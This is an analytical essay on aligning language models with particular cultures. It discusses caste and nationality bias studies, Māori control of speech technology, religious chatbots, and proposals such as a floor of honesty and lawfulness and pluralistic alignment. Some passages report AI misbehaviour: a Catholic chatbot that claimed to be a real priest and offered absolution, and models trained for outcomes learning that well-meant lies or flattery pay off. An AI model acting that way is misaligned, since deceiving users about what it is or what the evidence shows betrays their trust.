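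On average, the models were strictest when both people came from the same country, and gave foreigners more room. A separate survey of 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States found that participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. The models' leniency is considerate to foreigners, but they seem to apply norms most strictly to insiders, who never chose those norms and among whom opinion may be most divided. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. For the best of them, GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation between its own variation and people's disagreement was only 0.24.

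### Do group rights justify the loss?

The philosopher Will Kymlicka addressed a similar conflict in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that liberal states should grant minority cultures some special rights, because people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices about their lives. He defended many "external protections", such as land rights and schooling in a minority language, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society. But he rejected "internal restrictions", such as a ban on leaving the group's religion, which stop members from questioning or abandoning the group's customs.

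The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, gave membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not to the children of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Julia Martinez, one of those women, could not challenge the rule in federal court. The decision protected the tribe's self-government, but it also left in place a rule that disadvantaged some of its women.

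Susan Moller Okin asked in a 1997 essay whether multiculturalism is bad for women. She objected that Kymlicka's distinction misses most of the control that cultures exercise over women, because that control happens at home, through the upbringing of girls, housework and expectations about marriage, and needs no formal rule. She also pointed out that a group's spokesmen tend to be its older men, and argued that states should consult younger women before granting group rights. She suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed itself.

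Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin was judging other women's religions from outside and with little knowledge of them. Bonnie Honig argued that many practices are more ambiguous than Okin allowed, since veiling, for instance, helps some women enter public life. Kymlicka accepted Okin's point about the home and regarded her as an ally. Chandran Kukathas argued, by contrast, that a liberal state should tolerate even illiberal groups as long as members are free to leave. Okin answered in 2002 that women are often the least able to leave, because they have less schooling, marry young and would lose their families.

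These arguments support only limited alignment between a model and a culture. They concern minorities that face a stronger society, so the majority in a sovereign state can't use them against its own dissenters. The majority could claim external protection against foreign AI companies, but a model that speaks the language and knows the customs would provide much of that. The model doesn't also need to hold the majority's values and apply them to the country's citizens.

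A chatbot that gives one-sided advice doesn't impose an internal restriction in Kymlicka's original sense, since it can't expel or punish anyone. The same model comes closer to imposing one if a benefits office uses it to decide whether a daughter has done enough for her mother to qualify for help.

Okin's argument applies more directly, because people consult chatbots in private about marriage, money and parents, which are matters she thought formal rights do not cover. Her point about spokesmen also applies to choosing raters. If a developer asks community leaders to approve the answers, the model may learn the views of older men and present them as everyone's.

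Switching to another chatbot is much easier than leaving a family, which weakens the case against a culturally aligned model that people choose freely. But being able to switch doesn't help someone whose employer or ministry chose the model, who speaks a language that only one model handles well, or who never notices the model's cultural slant.

A model that treats every woman who follows a custom as a victim of that custom would make the mistake al-Hibri criticized in her reply to Okin. The daughter may sincerely want to take her mother in, and she shouldn't have to defend that choice to a chatbot any more than a daughter who chooses a care home should.

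### Does a model trained on the past slow a culture's change?

Cultures change partly because dissenters persuade other people. A model trained on past values might slow this change by repeating the old majority view to each new generation, whose writing then becomes training data for the next model.

Models' pictures of countries seem somewhat out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compared these pictures with survey waves from 36 countries whose values had changed measurably. The closest wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.0 years older for Claude Opus 4.8. In ten countries whose values had shifted steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the typical change. Naming the year in the prompt barely helped.

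The lag is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The survey wave that best matches a model's description of a country can be earlier than the latest wave but never later, so random errors in the description also count as lag. In four other countries, whose values had hardly changed, the models showed more change than the survey did, which doesn't fit a general bias towards stability. A lag of a few years is also shorter than that of many school textbooks. The study measured how models describe countries, not how they affect people who consult them.

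For an effect on people, there has to be a feedback loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one with a single AI system and N − 1 users who are all estimating the same quantity. The system gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the system's opinion a weight of λ₂. Opinions that pass from the users to the system and back return with a strength of

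(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

Users don't realise that the system is partly repeating their own views, so they mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. If the expression is below 1, the effect of this repetition fades and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows faster than evidence and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the expression above 1.

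The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that users never talk to one another and never learn to discount the echo. It also deals with questions that have a true answer, and disputes about family duty may not have one.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an authority, which had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. They had started evenly balanced on one topic, so the loop shifted their overall position as well as ending their disagreement. A loop like this could change a culture quickly or keep it from changing.

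Their evidence from real users is mixed. In WildChat conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the individual heavy users they followed, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically clear. The researchers call this evidence early-stage. It also covers only which ideas people raise with a chatbot, and people who raise the same subject may disagree about it.

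A model can help dissenters too. The daughter may never have met anyone who chose a care home without shame, and a chatbot can explain how such people think. Since most general-purpose models lean towards self-expression, they may already be speeding up change in traditional societies. Aligning the models with local values would remove that influence, which conservatives would welcome and many dissenters would regret.

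While support for a new custom grows from 10% to 49%, a model matched to the majority keeps giving the old answer, and people who rely on it may not notice the change. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Those who learned the real figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A model that exaggerates agreement, as models did on religion in the study by Pothugunta and Lalor, could keep such men quiet, while one that reported the split accurately could speed up the change.

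## How do the risks differ from one community to another?

The same kind of cultural alignment can be nearly harmless in one community and dangerous in another, depending on how much power whoever deploys the model has over people. A tribal radio station and a national government can both want a model that fits their people, but only the government can use it to decide who gets a pension.

### Features that change the risks

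A community's power over other people probably matters most. Suppose a model that sorts job applications halves an outsider's chance of getting each job. If the community using the model controls 2% of the jobs in a region, the outsider loses about 1% of her chances overall. If the community controls 80% of the jobs, the same bias reduces her chances by 40%.

Mistakes have worse consequences in communities with strict norms. Where people punish small lapses, the ratings a model learns from will also be harsh, so the model will take more points off the foreign carer who opens with her hourly rate. Members who disagree with their community's norms are worse off where leaving is hard, as Okin argued about women.

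A community can face risks whether it has a lot of recorded text or very little. A large nation gives developers plenty of text, but much of it comes from ministries and newspapers. A people with little text depends on a few archives, and whoever looks after them strongly influences what a model learns. The risks also depend on who is entitled to speak for the group. Elders or bishops can correct a model that gets their culture wrong, but Okin's worry about spokesmen applies to them too.

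### Tight and loose cultures

Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, calls a culture tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and high tolerance. To measure this, her team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. The survey asked how far they agreed with six statements about their country, for example that other people strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour.

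People in some countries tend to agree with almost any statement. To correct for this, the researchers calculated

adjusted answer = answer − the person's average answer to the whole questionnaire,

and based each nation's score on the adjusted answers. The scores run from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan. India scored 11.0, Japan 8.6, China 7.9, the United States 5.1 and New Zealand 3.9.

The respondents also judged how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and eating, would be in each of 15 places, such as a funeral, a bank and a park. People in tight nations found less of this behaviour acceptable (a correlation of 0.55). After allowing for national wealth, Gelfand found that tight nations had more autocratic governments (0.47) and less open media (−0.53). A developer who aligns a model with a tight nation may therefore face both strict unwritten norms and a lot of official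 text.

The scores are a rough guide at best. They are more than twenty years old, and each sample had about 200 people, roughly half of them students. Differences between nations accounted for only about 13% of the variation in individual answers. The rest was variation within nations, including some measurement error. India's respondents answered in Hindi, even in Coimbatore, where most people speak Tamil. New Zealand's respondents were from Wellington and answered in English, so we can learn little about Māori communities from the country's low score. The study didn't test any AI models, and the idea that a model aligned with a tight culture would treat outsiders more harshly is a prediction.

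### India and its own models

India is a majority nation with state support for its own models. Madgula (2026) reports in *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* that the government-funded BharatGen and two companies, Sarvam and Gnani.ai, unveiled new models in February 2026.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's IT ministry, compared the company's earlier Sarvam-M with four foreign models. Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian law, history, health policy, farming and local government, and the next best model scored 30%. On questions about social stereotypes, Sarvam-M also scored 60%, but Google's Gemma 2 scored 100%. Each model answered only five questions per test, so even the gap between the best and worst models could be due to chance. But the two tests measure different things, since a model can correctly answer that the constitution bans caste discrimination and still pick the Brahmin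 as the clever person in a question about stereotypes.

Caste is a hereditary ranking. Brahmins, traditionally priests and teachers, come first, followed by Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others used to call untouchable, are outside these four groups and rank below them. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat caste when they assess possible marriages. They made 25 versions of each of 200 anonymous profiles from the matrimonial website Shaadi.com, one for each combination of five castes and five income levels. Five models then rated each match on a scale of 1 to 10, taking the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who "comes from a traditional family".

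The table gives GPT-5-nano's ratings for social acceptance when a man was assessing a woman. Each figure is the number of points a woman lost compared with a woman of the man's own caste with an otherwise identical profile.

| Woman's caste | Brahmin man | Dalit man |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 0 | 3.81 |
| Kshatriya | 2.68 | 3.47 |
| Vaishya | 2.86 | 3.46 |
| Shudra | 3.20 | 2.90 |
| Dalit | 3.31 | 0 |

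Naik and colleagues summarise the pattern as a penalty of 1.04 points for each step between the two castes. From a Brahmin man's perspective, that would put a Dalit woman 4.16 points below a Brahmin woman, which overstates the gap, and a Kshatriya woman only 1.04 points below, which greatly understates it. Most of the penalty comes from belonging to a different caste at all, and the caste ranking adds a smaller amount. Income has little effect, since moving from the highest to the lowest bracket lowered the score by only 0.27 points.

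One of the five models was BharatGPT, a small model tuned for Indian languages and contexts (not to be confused with BharatGen). It also gave lower ratings to Dalits and to more distant castes, although the strong preference for one's own caste was clearest in GPT, Gemini and Llama. Local tuning evidently didn't remove the hierarchy. The study didn't test the same model before tuning, so it can't show whether tuning added to the hierarchy.

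A low rating for an inter-caste match may also be accurate. In a 2012 survey, about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, and a traditional family might well object to such a marriage. The rating becomes favouritism when a matrimonial site uses it to decide whose profile to show first.

Models can stereotype people when a habit implies their group, even if they avoid doing so when the group is named. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 general-purpose models questions that couldn't be settled from the information given, so the right answer was "unknown". Some versions of the questions named a person's group, while others mentioned only a habit, such as wearing a janeu, the sacred thread that marks a Brahmin. In one example, a small Llama model declined to answer about a "Muslim" or a man called Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about someone who "prays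 five times a day".

In the open-weight models, bias was more than six times as high when a group was indicated by its habits as when it was named by a label. It was worst for caste and mildest for gender. Showing the models worked examples cut the bias from habits by 79%, but caste bias was still four times that of any other category. The comparison between caste and the other categories is less reliable than the one between habits and labels, because the caste questions came from a different dataset and only ten people checked the caste habits. Still, a developer who tests a model only with named groups could easily miss most of the bias.

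India's institutions differ in ideology. A model that follows matrimonial practice will learn to keep castes apart, while one that follows the constitution will learn that untouchability is illegal. Both could accurately be labelled "aligned with India". *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of the constitution, describes a method that steers a model's choice of words towards constitutional principles. The method reduced caste bias in several older models, including one made for Hindi. It is unknown how far the Indian state's outlook has shaped the new national models, or how they would judge a dispute between India and Pakistan.

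### Levels of outsider within one country

The same Indian can be an insider in one comparison and an outsider in another. A Hindu Dalit belongs to the majority when a model compares religions, but not when it compares castes. When the comparison is by citizenship, an Indian Muslim is an insider and a Bangladeshi Muslim is an outsider.

General-purpose models already favour some of these groups. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), ChatGPT-5 often completed a sentence about a sewage cleaner with "Dalit", and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,200 stories that the older GPT-4 Turbo wrote about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The dominant religion and castes appeared more often in the stories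 than in the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes reduced the bias, but substantial bias remained.

The risks also differ between communities within a country. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested stereotypes about groups in Goa, a small state on India's west coast, by giving models pairs of similar sentences. In English, five models preferred the sentence with the caste stereotype 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Two of the models, MuRIL and IndicBERT, were made for Indian languages. Their bias was 16 and 20 percentage points higher for groups known throughout India than for specifically Goan ones.

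The two models may still be unfair to Goans. Konkani, the local language, has its own caste names, such as *Chardo* for a group comparable to the Kshatriyas, and a model may have seen too little text about Chardos to have learned a stereotype. More local text would narrow this gap, but it might also introduce local prejudices. *Lost in Translation* (2026) similarly warns that a lower bias score on a translated test doesn't show that a model is fairer.

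### Māori control of Māori speech technology

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ. It has run a radio station since 1990 and now builds software that turns spoken Māori into text. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone whose recordings Te Hiku Media uses has consented and still owns them.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how the team increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours of audio. The usual measure of such software is

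word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10%. But during testing, a new version that worked better when speakers took turns began to fail on a northern accent. Many northerners pronounce *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled it correctly, but the new one sometimes split such words into meaningless pieces. The language specialists held back the release. The team suspected that 930 added hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as an "h", so they added about 90 hours of Māori with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. This fixed the problem and also lowered the error rate.

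In-group preference is a small risk here because the software doesn't evaluate people. The favouritism is in who may use it and who benefits. Te Hiku's licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), covers all outside partners and requires every product to benefit Māori, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The licence also bans use for discrimination or surveillance. A foreign company that won't accept these terms loses a business opportunity.

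Unwritten norms mostly affect Māori. The faulty version would have imposed English pronunciation habits on northern speakers, whose accent the specialists happened to know. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the software is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, so people who mix the languages get worse results. Te Hiku also wants learners to aim to sound like native speakers, and a pronunciation app based on that ideal could make a city-born learner feel that her Māori is inferior. Leoni and colleagues don't report any such effect, and reviving a language requires some idea of how it should sound.

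The institutional risk comes from relying on so few people. Two or three language and data specialists review each version alongside the engineers, and a tribal radio archive supplied much of the material. The specialists' outlook will shape what counts as good Māori. But they answer to a community that can identify them and argue with them, which most users of a commercial chatbot cannot do with its developers. The five tribes also do not speak for all Māori. In a separate project, the researcher Keegan decided not to publicly release a synthetic Māori voice, and wants the three tribes of the speaker, Katipa, to be its guardians rather than the university.

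All of this work is on speech technology, so Te Hiku has little reason to teach a model moral values. A Māori chatbot that advised people on land disputes or family duties would carry more risk, even under the same licence.

### Religious chatbots

Many religious communities have a written canon and someone with authority to interpret it, but a chatbot's makers may not have that authority. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in California, launched an animated priest called Father Justin. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest, offered absolution and approved of baptising a baby in Gatorade. Within days, the organisation removed the character's collar and title. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, takes a more cautious approach, looking up and citing Church documents.

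Hindu chatbots have been less tied to any religious authority. In 2023, Indian programmers released several that answered as Krishna, drawing on the Bhagavad Gita. When Rest of World journalists tried them, some answered that killing could be acceptable if it was one's duty. That is a crude reading of a passage in which Krishna urges a warrior to fight. Commentators have argued for centuries about what the passage means.

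These are incidents, with no count of how often such answers occur, so any comparison of the three risks relies on argument. Favouring the religion does little harm when a chatbot advises only believers, but it would harm outsiders if a religious school used the chatbot to choose among pupils of several faiths. Unwritten norms should be a smaller problem for a chatbot that cites documents, since an outsider can read the rule and dispute it. But the documents won't cover unwritten customs, such as who may sit in the front pew.

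Institutional ideology is the most serious of the three for this kind of chatbot. Official Catholic teaching forbids contraception, but surveys find that most American Catholics accept it. A model that follows Church documents would call contraception a sin, while one that follows Catholics' survey answers would not. The first answer is a fair account of doctrine if the model presents it that way. But it would mislead a married woman who wants to know how other Catholics live, and she may find it difficult to ignore if her family treats the chatbot as an authority.

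### AI developers as a community

Schmer-Galunder argues that AI developers have a culture with its own origin stories, though they rarely describe themselves that way. She cites the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who found that the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea used stories of ancestors emerging from the earth at particular places to justify present claims to land. In her view, Silicon Valley's stories about visionary founders, and about AI that will either save or kill everyone, similarly justify who gets to build AI and make its arrival seem inevitable. The comparison is suggestive, but developers openly disagree about these stories, and their critics know them just as well.

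The labels in a dataset can hide a moral norm. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs behind the advances in computer vision of the 2010s, sorted pictures of people into 2,833 subcategories taken from an existing list of English words. The scholar Kate Crawford found a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern" and a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic". Developers treated the categories as neutral, so the people in the photographs had no reason to expect to be judged morally.

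Professional norms also spread across national borders. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine an Indian developer, Aarav, who takes an educational tool to village schools and finds that its makers tested it for individual achievement and competition, while the villagers value shared success. Being Indian doesn't help Aarav avoid this mismatch, because the test came with the tool. Hiring more developers from other countries would therefore solve only part of the problem if they all learn to measure success in the same way.

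It is unclear whether models favour people who resemble their developers. There is more evidence of a common outlook. The Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues tested gave similar moral answers, though shared training text could also explain this. Developers can change jobs more easily than a Dalit can change caste, and nearly everyone who uses the developers' products is outside their community. This small community may be the most powerful of the four by the first of the five features.

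Schmer-Galunder compares a world with one dominant outlook in AI to the German forests that eighteenth-century foresters replanted in straight rows for timber. Output rose at first, but after several generations the soil was poor and the trees were dying. The comparison is a good argument against a single global model. But if each country's model repeated its majority's view, there would be more variety between countries and still little within any of them, like several plantations side by side.

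### When the same rule protects and when it excludes

Te Hiku's arrangement has three main rules. The community's specialists must approve each release, outsiders must accept the community's licence, and every product must benefit the community's members. A national government could adopt all three by applying them to the nation instead of Māori. Officials would then approve models, foreign firms would accept the state's terms, and products would have to serve the national interest.

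The effects would depend on what alternatives people have. Someone who disagrees with Te Hiku, including a Māori speaker who dislikes its idea of good pronunciation, can use English-language software from a large company. A citizen whose government licenses every model has fewer options. If officials decide that stories about caste violence harm the nation, a Dalit writer can't go to a competitor for help writing one. In Kymlicka's terms, the rules that give a small people external protection can also help a state impose internal restrictions.

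A community's strength also depends on whom it is dealing with. India's government is in a fairly weak position when it bargains with an American AI company for access to the best models, and it has a good case for building its own. But it is very powerful when it uses one of those models to assess a Muslim tenant or a migrant from Bangladesh, and it needs no protection from either. Similarly, a tribal council may have little power against the state but a lot over an individual member. The test should therefore be who is making decisions about whom in each use of a model. Te Hiku's ban on discrimination and surveillance would be worth copying anywhere, although a government that adopted it would have to enforce it against itself.

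A strong organisation can also share its tools without taking control. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku's Papa Reo project is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech technology and keep their data. A large country could share tools with its linguistic minorities on the same terms.

### The four cases compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about the uses described above. Entries marked "measured" rest on test results, and those marked "argued" rest on reasoning or isolated examples.

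| Community | In-group preference | Tacit norms | Institutional ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nation (India) | High. Measured for caste, including in BharatGPT; argued for foreigners | High. Measured in general-purpose models, where habits set off stereotypes; argued for national models | High. Argued: the state and the marriage market have more text and power than dissenters |
| Indigenous people (Māori, Te Hiku Media) | Low. Argued: the software doesn't judge people | Moderate, mainly for members. Measured: lower accuracy for bilingual speech; argued for learners | Moderate. Argued: a few specialists define good speech |
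| Religious community | Low for advice to believers, high for selecting people. Argued | Low if the chatbot cites written rules. Argued | High. Argued: official doctrine can hide what members believe |
| AI developers | Unknown. Argued: they choose the tests and the raters | High. Argued, with ImageNet's labels as an example | High. Measured: Chinese and American models give similar answers; argued: professional culture is a cause |

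## Can a model respect cultures without being tied to one?

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to discipline his eight-year-old son, who lies about his homework and has sworn at his grandmother. In the father's country, 70% of people think parents sometimes need to hit a child, and the law allows it. The grandmother says a few smacks with a slipper would solve the problem.

A model that had adopted the country's values might give the father advice on how hard to hit the boy. A model with American defaults might suggest sending the boy to his room, even though he shares it with his grandmother. Researchers have proposed several designs that try to avoid both answers, and each would give the father different advice.

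Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. UNICEF counts shouting and insults as violent discipline, so the gap between practice and belief is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a model trained on what parents do would probably give answers more favorable to hitting than a model trained on what they tell surveys.

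### A floor with local adaptation above it

In June 2026, Kazeev and Phan proposed that developers start from a floor, a set of standards that a model keeps in every culture. Their floor has four parts, and each can be checked against something other than popular approval.

| Standard | What the model must do | What developers can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Solve the user's actual problem | Results, on a measure fixed in advance |
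| Factual accuracy | Get facts right, with suitable confidence | Forecasting scores and similar tests |
| Honesty | Avoid statements that its own probabilities mark as false or misleading | Whether its stated confidence matches those probabilities |
| Lawfulness | Refuse to help with bribes, faked evidence or evasion of legitimate courts | How predictably and impersonally rules apply |

Competence is the goal, and the other three are limits on how the model may pursue it. In the language of optimisation, the model should

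maximise competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

A model therefore can't give up a little honesty to make an answer much more useful. Refusing is always within the limits, so the model can refuse when every useful answer would break them, but it shouldn't refuse by habit.

Above the floor, the model can adapt its manners to the local culture. It can also adapt its recommendations where no outside standard shows that one side is right. But it should not treat a bribe as an ordinary fee, even where most people do. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish numbered versions of the floor, let affected communities challenge them, and check that localised models still meet the floor for different groups of users.

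They argue that developers already accept the principle. Human raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, but AI companies treat the resulting flattery as a defect to remove. If developers may overrule people's taste for flattery, they may overrule other preferences too. However, the argument shows only that developers may sometimes overrule preferences, not which ones they should overrule.

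Kazeev and Phan also cite research suggesting that the values a prompt elicits from a model work through different internal mechanisms from its default values. If so, a developer could adapt a model with instructions without changing its underlying values. That might avoid the spread of trained-in values that Liu and colleagues found.

### Is the floor itself Western?

One objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law came together from the European Enlightenment, and that calling them objective hides who chose them. Kazeev and Phan admit that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that the kind of target matters, whatever its origin. The accuracy of a statement depends on reality and the competence of advice depends on its results, so neither changes with the population being served. A model's view of gender roles has no such outside check, and a developer can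 only add up people's preferences.

This reply doesn't quite work. A developer could measure how often wives obey their husbands, and that measure wouldn't depend on anyone's preferences either, but it wouldn't make obedience a culturally neutral target. An outside check can show whether a model meets a standard, but not whether the standard belongs in the floor or should outrank other things people care about. In some countries, for example, families often ask doctors not to tell an elderly patient that she has cancer. A test can establish that the doctor's answer misled her, but it can't settle whether the truth mattered more than her peace of mind.

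A better argument, which Kazeev and Phan use against a rival theory, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information, competent help, honest partners and predictable rules. For example, a devout farmer and an atheist banker both need to know whether a well is poisoned. Kazeev and Phan compare these aids to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, the things people have reason to want whatever else they want.

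The argument is strongest for accuracy and competence. Kazeev and Phan concede that it is less certain for honesty and lawfulness, because even well-informed people might approve of some well-meant lies that the floor would still forbid. Predictable rules also don't help an official whose family lives on favours. On these two points, Kazeev and Phan are taking a moral position that needs a moral defence. It may well be the right position, and plenty of people in every country resent lying officials.

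They would also settle for a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's, because a model that lectured every salesman about honesty would lose its users. For example, the model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They insist that the direction is always toward greater integrity and only the strictness varies, but a model could then be less strict in one country than in another.

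### Does the floor settle the father's case?

A model can answer much of a culturally disputed question, such as whether parents should spank their children, by reporting the evidence accurately. In 2016, Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor combined 75 studies covering about 161,000 children and found that children whose parents spanked them tended to have more problems, including aggression and poor mental health. Most such studies can't rule out that difficult children get hit more. In 2005, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues compared families in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. The link between physical discipline and children's aggression and anxiety was weaker where such discipline was normal, but it didn't disappear.

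An accurate answer would include both findings, even though the second might encourage the father to use the slipper. Kazeev and Phan foresee the temptation to leave the second one out. A model trained only for good outcomes would learn that some lies are useful, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Telling the father that one smack will scar his son for life might protect the boy, but it would break the honesty rule. The model may choose which points to emphasise and how to order them, as an honest doctor does.

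Legality is little help here, because more than 130 jurisdictions still allow parents to hit children at home. But the model should tell the father what his own law permits.

Competence depends on what the father is trying to achieve. Kazeev and Phan write that the user's goal determines how success is measured, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate trade-off. If the father wants a truthful, kind son in ten years, the evidence counts against using the slipper, but it may work if he wants the swearing to stop tonight. If he thinks a boy who insults his grandmother deserves some pain, studies of outcomes can't settle whether he is right.

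The floor doesn't protect the son directly. Its four standards concern the truth, the law and the problem of the person asking, who isn't the son. Kazeev and Phan mention that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, and they credit the floor with keeping models from endorsing domestic violence and caste segregation. But marrying within one's caste is legal, and a model could give a family competent, accurate and honest help with it. A further principle against helping one person harm or degrade another would stop the model. Kazeev and Phan seem to assume this principle, and they should add it to the floor. Adding it would reopen the argument about culture, because people disagree about what harms a child.

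The same omission limits what the floor can do about the three risks. An employer who wants the best carer would get an assessment that ignores nationality, since nationality doesn't make anyone better at the job. But if the employer wants someone who "fits in", a competent model will find someone who fits even the unwritten norms. Official ideology is even harder to catch. Kazeev and Phan define honesty by the model's own probabilities, so a model that has learned from thousands of newspaper reports that ministers build bridges counts as honest when it repeats this. Accuracy tests would catch false statements but could miss a slant in what the model leaves out.

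### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to serve many value systems.

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable in public debate. The father would learn that many older people in his country favour the slipper, that psychologists mostly advise against it, and that other parents take away football for a week. This is respectful and might be enough for him.

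However, somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The slipper has 70% support in the father's country, so it counts as reasonable there whatever the evidence. Kazeev and Phan like this form of pluralism but would use it only for questions above the floor.

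An Overton model takes no side, so it is less likely to favour the in-group when it gives advice. But a list of views doesn't help anyone choose between two carers, and whoever chooses can still be partial. Tacit norms remain a problem because people rarely voice them as opinions, so they shape the range of views without appearing in it. Institutional ideology is the biggest problem for an Overton model. Where newspapers never criticise the minister, criticism of him may fall outside the Overton window, and the model will present the range the government has narrowed as if it were the full range of opinion.

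A *steerable* model takes on whichever perspective someone selects. If the father asks for a traditional family's view, the answer is the slipper, and if he asks for a child psychologist's, the answer is different. All three risks can return when the model adopts a perspective. In tests by Hou and colleagues, assigning models a nationality made some of them estimate foreigners' feelings as weaker. A request for a traditional family's view also leaves out the family's unwritten rules and which of its beliefs came from state television, so the model fills these in from its training.

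The father can switch the perspective off, but the foreign carer can't if an employer selected it.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as the population would, like the model matched to the full spread of views on ageing parents. This suits a researcher predicting how people would respond to a campaign against smacking, but it is a strange way to advise parents. When such a model makes decisions, it reproduces prejudice in proportion to how common it is. If 30% of local employers would reject the carer for being foreign, the model would do the same 30% of the time.

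A model matched to the spread of people's answers reproduces their tacit norms in the same proportions. On ideology, a model matched to anonymous surveys may be closer to what people think than one trained on official text, as the surveys on wasta suggest. Ordinary post-training seems to work against this matching. Sorensen and colleagues found that models were generally closer to the spread of human answers before post-training than after it.

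The three forms address whose views a model represents, and none is mainly about protecting outsiders. Someone whose views are well represented in a model's answers can still lose a job because of the model.

### Negotiated standards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that matching preferences is the wrong aim. Preferences don't capture the reasons behind them, and people often hold values that they can't rank on one scale. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, much as a nurse or an accountant does, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

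Parents, teachers, doctors and adults whose own parents hit them might help set the standard for a parenting adviser. They could agree that the adviser should never explain how to hit a child, while a model that helps novelists could still describe a beating. Because the standard depends on the model's job, developers wouldn't need to choose one set of values for every use.

Asking for reasons would also help with the father. Kazeev and Phan credit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with the idea of asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. If the father wants the slipper only because he thinks it teaches honesty, his answer may change. Kazeev and Phan call this an incomplete improvement, because people's existing beliefs can influence their answers to that question too.

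Their main objection is that negotiators with bad values may reach a bad agreement that looks legitimate because it was negotiated. Whether this objection is fair depends on the kind of agreement. In a real negotiation, the outcome reflects who has power, and eight-year-olds have none. Some philosophers instead ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject. A boy could reasonably reject being hit with a slipper, but that conclusion comes from the philosopher's judgement rather than from an actual negotiation.

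In principle, this proposal does more for outsiders than the others, because the foreign carer has a stake in how a hiring model works and so gets a say. She would also be useful, because she has probably run into norms that locals have never put into words and so can't easily negotiate over. In practice, it would be difficult because somebody must decide whom to invite, and the people a model rejects tend to be scattered and hard to find.

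### A patchwork of norms

In a 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that reasonable people would converge on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They compare social progress to sewing an "ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt", and they regard alignment as managing conflict between people who will keep disagreeing.

They recommend four principles. A model should take account of its setting, communities should be able to customise it, it should keep adapting as norms change, and many centres should share its oversight. The father might therefore get one answer from a clinic's app, another from his church's chatbot and a third from a general assistant. People already follow different norms in different settings. For example, a joke that is acceptable in a pub can get someone sacked at a school.

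In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt the same four principles for AI that helps people to flourish. They worry that such a system could become paternalistic by pushing users towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. They make consent the test, so users may authorise a model to hold them to their own long-term goals, but nobody else should set those goals for them.

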